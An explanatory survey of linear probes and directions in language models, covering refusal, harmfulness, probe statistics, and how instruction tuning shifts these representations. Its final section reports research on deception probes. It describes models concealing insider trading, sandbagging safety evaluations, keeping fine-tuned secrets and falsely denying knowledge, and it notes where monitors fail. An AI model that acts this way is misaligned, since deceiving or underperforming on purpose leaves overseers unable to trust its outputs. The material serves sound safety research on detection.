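# Linear Representations of Undesired Behaviours in Language Models and How Instruction Tuning Changes Them

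## Activations, directions and the training stages of a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that comparing a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold is often enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, true statements from false ones, or prompts the model will refuse from those it will answer. This calculation corresponds to a flat boundary in the space of possible activations, which is why researchers speak of linear representations.

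Much of this work concerns chat models. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A boundary that researchers find in the finished model may have formed in either stage. It may also have no effect on the model's behaviour, since differences between texts can change the activations without changing the answer.

### One request, from text to first token

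When a user asks a chat model how to pick a lock, software first places the question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show which words come from the user and where the reply should start. It then splits the resulting string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models simply continue a sequence of tokens, as base models do. Templates can differ even between models built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's template. Many templates end with tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

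The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Arditi and colleagues (2024) use in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with *x*(*i*, *l*) for the activation of token *i* at the start of layer *l*:

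*x*(*i*, *l* + 1) = *x*(*i*, *l*) + attention output + MLP output

Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the stream of token *i*. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. A token's activation can therefore reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the example, the activation at "how" contains no information about the later word "lock", but the activation at the end of the question can reflect the whole question. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to compute a score for every item in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

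Researchers look for directions in the residual stream because every layer takes weighted sums of the stream as its input and adds weighted sums back. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave its behaviour unchanged. A meaningful quantity may therefore lie along a direction that combines many entries of an activation just as well as in a single entry.

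The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the answer. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request, but only the template's last token directly produces the first word of the reply, which is often "Sorry" or "Sure". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) relies on this pattern, since a few tokens of the answer are typically enough to tell whether the model is refusing.

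Reasoning models write a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that the model could decide whether to refuse before, during or at the end of that text. The template's last token may therefore come too early to show the decision.

### Directions and subspaces

Real activations have thousands of entries, but an activation with only two can be drawn as a point on graph paper. In this example, the activations for harmless requests are scattered around a mean of (1, 1) and those for harmful requests around a mean of (4, 5). The arrow from the harmless mean to the harmful mean is (3, 4), which is five units long. This arrow is a direction, and it is called the difference in means because it equals the harmful mean minus the harmless mean.

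To classify a new request, we drop a perpendicular from its point to the line of the arrow and measure how far along the line it lands. This distance is the projection. The harmless centre has a projection of 1.4 and the harmful centre has one of 6.4, so the halfway mark is 3.9. A request at (3, 2) has a projection of 3.4, which puts it on the harmless side. In the usual interpretation, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets out, a larger projection means the concept is more strongly present. Researchers also use the arrow to steer the model, by adding some multiple of it to an activation while the model runs. In the picture, this moves a harmless point towards the harmful cloud.

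Some features need more than one direction. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A line cannot preserve that circular order, so the representation needs a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Whether this counts as linear depends partly on the definition. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the plane as a two-dimensional linear feature, whereas Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the circle among the counterexamples to the hypothesis.

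A direction can also mix several features. Models store many features in overlapping subspaces, a condition called superposition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other differences between them. If the harmful requests in a data set are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the direction between the centres of the two groups will partly reflect the difference between commands and questions.

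### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all the features a network uses are directions. The circular features refute this version, at least if a direction is taken to be one-dimensional. The weak version, in which some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that it is not one of those features.

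Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making such a claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of data. Their best illustration is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes of the same model for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer, because the feature was defined differently.

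Even with all four items fixed, the phrase can carry three separate claims.

- **A linear probe can read the property.** Some set of weights predicts the property from the activation with an error below a stated tolerance, on stated data. This is a claim about how the activation depends on the input, and the test ignores everything that happens later in the network.
- **Moving along the direction changes behaviour.** Adding a vector to the activations makes the output more French, say, or more likely to be a refusal.
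- **The model itself uses the direction.** In ordinary running, later layers pick up the value along the direction and the output depends on it.

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues show that they are different kinds of object. If the first coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, the first coordinate of the steering vector is also multiplied by ten, while the probe's first weight must be divided by ten to give the same readings. The two lists therefore agree only under a particular choice of scale and angle for the axes.

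Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove that a suitable inner product exists under certain assumptions. Under this "causal inner product", concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, lie at right angles. The proof covers only the representation just before the output, but Lee and colleagues observe that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has yet explained why.

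Park and colleagues also give an example of how a probe can mislead. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on signs that a text is about men. It would score well on that text, but its weights would be a poor guide to how the model handles French.

Steering along a direction can change a model's output even if the model does not normally use that direction. A strong enough push may produce activations that no real input would, and the model's behaviour in that case is weak evidence about its normal operation. A closer test replaces the value along the direction with the value that a different real input would have produced, then checks that the output changes to match. Lee and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of use, which requires the intervention to produce the corresponding change in the output, not just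 any change.

### What counts as an undesired behaviour

Researchers apply the same methods to three quite different things: harmful requests written by users, harmful or false outputs written by the model, and lasting traits of the model such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A harmful or false output can follow an innocent question. One flattering answer does not establish sycophancy, which is a pattern over many conversations.

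Refusal is on the list for a different reason. Developers train models to refuse some requests to prevent harm, but refusal is undesired when the request is harmless, as an over-cautious model might refuse the question about locks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a typical refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale for the objection. In the online discussion of their paper, Zhao and colleagues say that they generally detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Such a search would miss a reply that gave only the rationale.

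Many studies label examples by the type of request, not by the model's behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows Arditi and colleagues in computing a "refusal direction" from harmful instructions in the AdvBench dataset and ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. If a chat model refuses nearly all the AdvBench instructions and answers nearly all the Alpaca ones, the harmful instructions are almost exactly the ones it refuses, so the data cannot show whether the direction tracks harmfulness or refusal.

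Zhao and colleagues address this ambiguity by adding the mismatched cases, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and they conclude that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. The ambiguity is worse for a base model, which has had little or no training to refuse anything. The prompts keep the same labels, so a probe that sorts them correctly is detecting some property of the requests that may have nothing to do with refusal.

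### From base model to instruct model

The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the data and intermediate model versions from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. The first is pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The second, "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The third uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle.

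Post-training starts from the base model and also has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning in the narrow sense, trains the model to imitate good answers to instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The result is the instruct model. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

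The distinction between base and instruct models is not sharp, because base models can also be trained on instructions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning in the midtraining of the Olmo 3 base model, to prepare it for later training stages. Finding a direction in this model therefore does not show that predicting ordinary text produced it.

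Comparisons between the later stages need similar care. Ai2 publishes separate versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and the model card for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists scores for each, so a researcher can compare the same model across stages. Du and colleagues also include a model with only supervised fine-tuning, but for the Llama family they use Tulu 3, which a different group trained from the same base model on its own data. Because Tulu 3 is not an earlier version of the Llama instruct model, a difference between the two may come from the data rather than the training stage.

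### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An influential view of how much post-training should change inside a model is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users, which mostly means style. Zhou and colleagues had turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with 1,000 examples. Others have achieved similar results by training under 1% of the parameters, or with only a well-designed prompt. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps rising long after the first few examples, which would be odd if the ability were already complete.

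*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the dispute to vague terms and proposes a measurable version of the hypothesis. The measure is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, counting any prompt, training data or extra weights as part of the program. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, brought the Olmo 3 32B base model to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6%.

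The 7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, whereas post-trained models improved little beyond about 10,000 bits. This suggests that post-training mainly reduces the number of bits needed to reach existing abilities, although it also raised the best scores. The post-training data included training examples for both of the main tasks in that comparison, which may explain part of the effect.

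This is decent support for the hypothesis as a claim about skills, but much weaker support for any claim about directions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested no tasks involving harm, refusal or deception. A short program can also have large internal effects. For example, a one-line prompt changes the activations of every token after it.

The hypothesis needs a separate test for undesired behaviours. It predicts that a base model already separates harmful from harmless requests, along roughly the same direction as the instruct model made from it, and that post-training mostly teaches the model to refuse the requests it already represents as harmful. If post-training instead creates the separation or rotates the direction, a probe fitted on the base model should lose much of its accuracy on the instruct model.

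## How linear separability is measured

To test that prediction, researchers need two sets of requests, a probe, and a measure of separation they can compare between models. Most studies follow roughly the same procedure but differ in details that can change the result, such as which token's activations they use and whether they refit the probe after tuning.

### From requests to a test score

The first step is to collect inputs that differ in the property of interest. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took 720 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections and 720 harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary instructions. They fitted their probes on 432 requests of each kind and tested them on the remaining 288 of each. Because the harmful and harmless requests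 came from different collections, a probe could partly learn to recognise the collection, and checking for this requires separate control experiments.

Researchers also have to choose the token position at which they read activations. In chat models, they usually read the last token of the request or of the template. Base models normally have no template, so comparing the two kinds of model involves a compromise. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) reads base models at the final input token and instruct models just before the answer, with the chat template in place. A difference between the models could then come from the template, so the paper repeats part of the comparison with identical inputs in six pairs of models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives every model the same raw text and averages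 the activations over the last eight tokens. This keeps the inputs equal but runs the instruct models outside the format they were trained on.

The researchers then run the model once on each prompt and store the activation at every layer. Some also store what each module adds to the residual stream. Weng and colleagues fit one probe on the stream just before a module's output is added and another just after, and call the difference in AUROC the separability gain. The gain can be near zero even when the module's output contains a readable signal, if the stream already held the same information.

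Researchers who train a probe at every layer must decide which result to report. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses the layer with the highest average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the probe's performance slightly. A stricter design chooses the layer without using the test data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, uses an inner round of cross-validation to choose the layer and an outer round to test it. Tsatsos also chose layers using only training prompts, and for Llama-3.1-8B the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Cao and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by taking the median result over layers between 50% and 95% of the model's depth.

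Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. The prompts Tsatsos used include contrasts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". If one kind of prompt were in the training set and its contrast in the test set, the probe would be tested on wording similar to its training data. Tsatsos therefore held out each kind together with its contrast.

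### Two ways to fit a direction

With *μ*₊ for the mean harmful activation and *μ*₋ for the mean harmless one, the difference in means and the score it gives a new activation *x* are:

*w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, score = *w* · *x*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), among others, uses this form. The formula does not account for how widely each class spreads around its mean. Suppose the two means differ by 1 in both entries of a two-entry activation, but within each class the first entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second has one of 10. The difference in means gives both entries equal weight, so noise from the second leaves the classes only 0.2 standard deviations apart. A probe that read only the first entry would put them 10 standard deviations apart.

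Logistic regression can find that better weighting, because it fits the weights to all the examples instead of the two centres. Researchers usually standardise the activations first, subtracting each entry's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that entries with large values do not dominate. The probe then turns the standardised activation *z* into a probability:

*P*(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

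Writing *y* = 1 for harmful examples and *y* = −1 for harmless ones, the fit chooses the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* × Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

The sum over the training examples is large when the probe gives low probability to the correct labels. The first term penalises large weights, and a smaller *C* makes this penalty stronger relative to the sum. Cao and colleagues used *C* = 0.05 and Tsatsos used 1, the default in a common software library.

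Logistic regression is the more flexible fit, but it does not always classify better than the difference in means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two on the same held-out medical facts. The mean AUROC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference in means, and on one unfamiliar style of writing the difference in means scored 0.070 higher. Logistic regression may have picked up details of the training text that did not generalise. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, its direction is the one that best classifies the training activations, which may differ from the line between the two class means.

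### Why perfect separation of the fitting data proves nothing

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. A probe makes no mistakes on the 864 requests used to fit it if *w* · *x* equals 1 for every request labelled harmful and −1 for every other request. This gives 864 equations with 4,096 unknowns, the weights in *w*. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any labels, so a probe can separate the requests perfectly even when the labels are random.

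Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings of *N* points in *d* dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce:

*S*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the point on either side, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can go on only one side. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so *S*(*N*, *d*−1) labellings become two, and *S*(*N*+1, *d*) = *S*(*N*, *d*) + *S*(*N*, *d*−1).

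When there are no more points than dimensions, all 2 to the power *N* labellings are separable. At *N* = 2*d*, half of them are, so in 4,096 dimensions a labelling of 8,192 points chosen by coin tosses has a 50% chance of being separable. The formula is easy to check by hand for the four corners of a square. A boundary that need not pass through the origin has one extra degree of freedom, so the count is *S*(4, 3) = 14 out of 16. The other two labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the remaining pair in the other.

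Cover also showed that when there are no more fitting points than dimensions, the fitting data alone don't determine the class of a new point. Some of the boundaries that separate the data put the new point in one class, and others put it in the other. Any success on new requests must therefore come from regularities in the activations and a fitting method that happens to exploit them.

Ordinary logistic regression also has no finite solution when a boundary separates the classes perfectly, a classical result that *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) builds on. Once a boundary makes no mistakes, doubling all the weights makes every probability more extreme and improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit. The penalty on large weights prevents this and selects one of the infinitely many boundaries that work. For random labels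 divided evenly between two classes, perfect separation becomes likely once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of points. If 90% of the labels are the same, just over a quarter is enough.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) had only 100 examples with 8,192 entries each, so a probe would fit any labels perfectly. Evidence of linear separability therefore has to come from held-out examples, on which a probe trained on random labels would score 0.5 on average. The study reports a held-out accuracy of 0.87, with the penalty chosen inside the training data, and compares it with the results of 200 random shuffles of the labels.

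### AUROC, d′ and retention

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If *s*₊ is the score of a random harmful request and *s*₋ that of a random harmless one, then

AUROC = *P*(*s*₊ > *s*₋)

It reaches 1 as soon as every harmful request outscores every harmless one, and it cannot rise further however wide the gap becomes. Separation does measure the gap. With *m*₊ and *m*₋ for the two mean scores and *σ*₊ and *σ*₋ for the two standard deviations, and equal numbers in each class,

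*d*′ = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / √((*σ*₊² + *σ*₋²) / 2)

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC and *d*′ can each be calculated from the other. In units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2. Tsatsos derives from this that AUROC equals Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. A *d*′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a *d*′ of 2 to 0.92 and a *d*′ of 4 to 0.998. AUROC barely increases beyond that, which is why Cao and colleagues also report *d*′. However, *d*′ uses only the mean and spread of each class, so it can be high even when a small group of harmful requests has very low scores.

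Retention compares the separation in two models:

retention = *d*′ in the fine-tuned model / *d*′ in the original model

The same ratio can result from the means moving closer together or the scores becoming more spread out. Its practical meaning also depends on the starting *d*′. A retention of 0.38 reduces a *d*′ of 10 to 3.8, which still corresponds to an AUROC of 0.996, but it reduces a *d*′ of 2 to 0.76, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.70.

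### A worked example with a fixed threshold

None of these three numbers depends on the threshold. In an invented example, harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful requests a mean of 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags any request that scores above 5. Fine-tuning then changes the scores in one of two ways.

| | Before tuning | Harmful mean falls to 3.8 | All scores rise by 5 |
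|---|---|---|---|
| Mean scores (harmless, harmful) | 0, 10 | 0, 3.8 | 5, 15 |
| *d*′ | 10 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Retention | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| AUROC | almost 1 | 0.996 | almost 1 |
| Harmful requests missed | almost none | 88% | almost none |
| Harmless requests flagged | almost none | almost none | 50% |

In the middle column, the threshold is 1.2 standard deviations above the new harmful mean, so the probe misses about 88% of harmful requests, the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. The probe still ranks the requests almost perfectly. Moving the threshold to 1.9, halfway between the new means, would cut the misses to about 3% but would also flag about 3% of harmless requests. In the last column, every score moves by the same amount, so the order of the requests does not change and the problem shows up only in the false alarms.

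Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this second kind of failure in public model updates. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model but kept the same probe. In the worst of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would produce that rise.

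A threshold usually comes from harmless examples alone. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as a quantile:

*τ* = the score that a share *α* of harmless calibration prompts exceeds

The false-positive rate is the share of other harmless prompts that score above *τ*, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting both, because AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. The false-positive rate can also miss its target, *α*, without any change to the model. A linear probe on Llama-2, with *α* set to 5% on curated instructions, flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts in a collection from real users.

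### Frozen and refit probes

Researchers can test a fine-tuned model with a frozen probe or a refit one. A frozen probe keeps the direction, standardisation and threshold fitted to the original model, so it shows whether that readout still works after fine-tuning. To refit a probe, researchers collect activations from the fine-tuned model and fit new weights, which shows whether any linear boundary separates the classes in those activations.

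Suppose the harmless mean stays at (0, 0) while fine-tuning moves the harmful mean from (10, 0) to (0, 10), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The frozen probe uses only the first entry, so its *d*′ falls from 10 to 0. A refit probe uses the second entry and gets a *d*′ of 10, because the classes are as separable as before, but along a different direction. If the refit probe had failed as well, the distinction would no longer be linearly readable at that token and layer. Cao and colleagues ran both tests on models that had come to refuse less. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 for the frozen probes and 0.67 for the refit ones, which suggests that nearly half of the loss came from a change in direction.

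A high score from a probe refit on the fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the model represents the same property as before, since the new probe may rely on another property that happens to fit the labels. A low score from a frozen probe, which is trained on the original model and applied unchanged, is also ambiguous, because a rotation of the whole activation space could ruin the probe without changing the model's behaviour. This is less of a concern when one model was trained from the other, because training starts from the same coordinates.

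Some studies divide by a different number. Tsatsos reports the "share kept", which is the frozen probe's *d*′ on the later model divided by the *d*′ of a probe refit on that model. If the original *d*′ is 4, and on the tuned model the frozen probe gets 3 and a refit probe gets 5, then retention is 3/4 = 0.75 but the share kept is 3/5 = 0.60. Both are correct, but only the share kept takes into account separation that the tuned model gained and the frozen probe misses.

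Refitting also produces a second direction, which researchers often compare with the first by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 is much larger than expected by chance, even though the angle between the vectors is about 73 degrees.

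The cosine between two directions depends heavily on the scale of their entries. The vectors (1, 0, 100) and (0, 1, 100) have a cosine of 0.9999, but dividing the last entry of each by 100 lowers it to 0.5. Residual streams contain a few entries with very large values, and Tsatsos found that cosines from unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single family of models, depending on which prompts were in the training set. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions. Even then, a low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that a probe has failed, because two directions can differ mainly in ways that hardly affect the scores of real prompts.

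### Testing for more than one dimension

One way to look for further dimensions is to remove the best direction from the stored activations and fit another probe to what remains. If *w* has length 1, the remainder is

*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x*) *w*

The researcher repeats this until a new probe does no better than chance on held-out data. The method needs a fitted classifier, such as logistic regression, because removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two class means equal, so a second difference in means from the same examples would be zero.

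The number of rounds tends to overstate the number of dimensions the property needs. In the earlier example with one quiet entry and one noisy one, the best probe uses almost only the quiet entry. After that probe's direction is removed, the noisy entry still separates the classes slightly, with an AUROC of about 0.53, so a second round would succeed given enough data, even though the second direction adds almost nothing to the first. A better check is whether a probe that uses both directions does clearly better on held-out requests than a probe that uses one.

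Researchers can also use principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. Because the method does not use labels, the largest components may reflect topic or length, while the property of interest lies along a smaller one. Applying the method to differences in activations between matched harmful and harmless prompts, or to a set of directions from different types of harm, can reduce this problem. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation among those directions, they lie close to one shared line, but if several components are needed, a subspace describes them better.

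### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

Some properties have no useful direction. If one class forms a small ring and the other a larger ring around the same centre, the difference in means is zero and no straight line separates them, but a probe that computes distance from the centre classifies every example correctly. To check for such cases, researchers fit a nonlinear probe to the same activations and compare it with the linear probe on the same held-out examples. Cao and colleagues used a small neural network with 256 hidden units. At the template's last token, the frozen network had a median retention of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for the frozen linear probe, so a curved boundary could still use some of the separation that the linear probe lost.

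Nonlinear probes need even more care with the fitting data. Cover showed that the counting argument extends to curved boundaries if the number of adjustable weights replaces the number of dimensions. A general quadratic boundary in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million weights, so it can fit any labelling of that many points in general position.

A nonlinear probe can also compute a property that the model never computed. For example, if a model stored two facts along separate directions, the probe could combine them into a third property. *Have I Seen Enough?* gives this as a reason for preferring a linear probe, whose success shows that the structure was already in the activations. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a linear probe also learns from the labels which of thousands of entries to combine, and it may find a combination that no later layer uses.

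## Probes for deception, sycophancy and other unwanted behaviours in a single model

A linear probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing what the labels marked. An example labelled "deceptive" may be a prompt that tells the model to deceive, a deceptive answer that someone wrote and fed through the model, or a lie that the model produced itself. A safety monitor has to catch the model's own lies, but these are the hardest to label, because a false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

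### The strategic-deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probe uses activations from layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its training examples come in pairs that share one factual statement. The researchers prompt the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other, and write the statement into the model's turn themselves.

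They also leave out the activations at the end of the statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remaining activations come only from text such as "The blue whale is the…", before the statement becomes true or false. Both halves of a pair contain the same words there, so a logistic regression can separate them only by how the earlier instruction changed the activations. The probe then scores every token of a new answer and flags the answer if the average score exceeds a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary Alpaca instructions.

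The training labels mark whether the model was told to deceive, but the tests came closer to real misbehaviour. In some, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 for tests of this kind. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report that the probe's AUROC was 0.964 on Roleplaying, a test with 371 scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

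The detection rate has held up less well. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could match the published 96% detection on Roleplaying only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each ordinary answer and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages, whereas the code took the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all the answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as described, detection fell to 73.2%. Because the scores were unchanged, this drop means the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The correction does not change AUROC.

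The probe also produces false positives. Natarajan and colleagues trained a version on Gemma 2 9B and found that it flagged many pieces of fiction. In another case, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

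### Lies of other kinds

With the original pair of prompts, Natarajan and colleagues' probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets. The scores ranged from 0.984, on a game with explicit instructions to lie, to 0.374, on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

To find out why the scores varied so much, they trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. With a pair of prompts about lying under pressure, the score on the hardest test set rose from 0.374 to 0.697. They picked the best pair for each set after seeing the results, which inflates the scores. However, when they chose the best pair using half of a test set, it was also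 the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

On nine of the ten test sets, probes trained on part of the set scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so the honest and deceptive answers in those sets are almost perfectly separable. But a direction that works on one set often fails on another.

Bajwa and Poesio applied the Apollo recipe to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layer 12 of 32. Their best AUROC was 0.992 on the AI Liar test but only 0.706 on Roleplaying. The honest and deceptive versions in AI Liar have identical questions and answers, and differ only in the situation described in the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the answers differ. AI Liar therefore resembles the training pairs, and the 0.992 mostly shows that the probe detects what the system prompt said.

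Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the gap between their score of 0.706 and the 0.964 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Cooney and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested the same kind of probe on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They instructed each model to lie in response to trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and the probe tended to work better on more capable models.

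They then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender, and used the models' chains of thought as evidence that the models still believed the truth. On these models, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold accounts for part of the drop. Fine-tuning may not be the main cause, because the probe also scored 0.50 on an ordinary model given a system prompt to keep the same secret about gender. A probe that reads the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted model but only 0.65 on the fine-tuned ones.

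**Denials of knowledge.** Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and lying replies, includes instructed lies, in which the model was told to deceive and got wrong something it otherwise gets right (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). It also includes lies that are harder to detect, in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer that it does know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's 139 lies of this second kind were plain denials. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe at layer 40 did barely better, at 0.936, and caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

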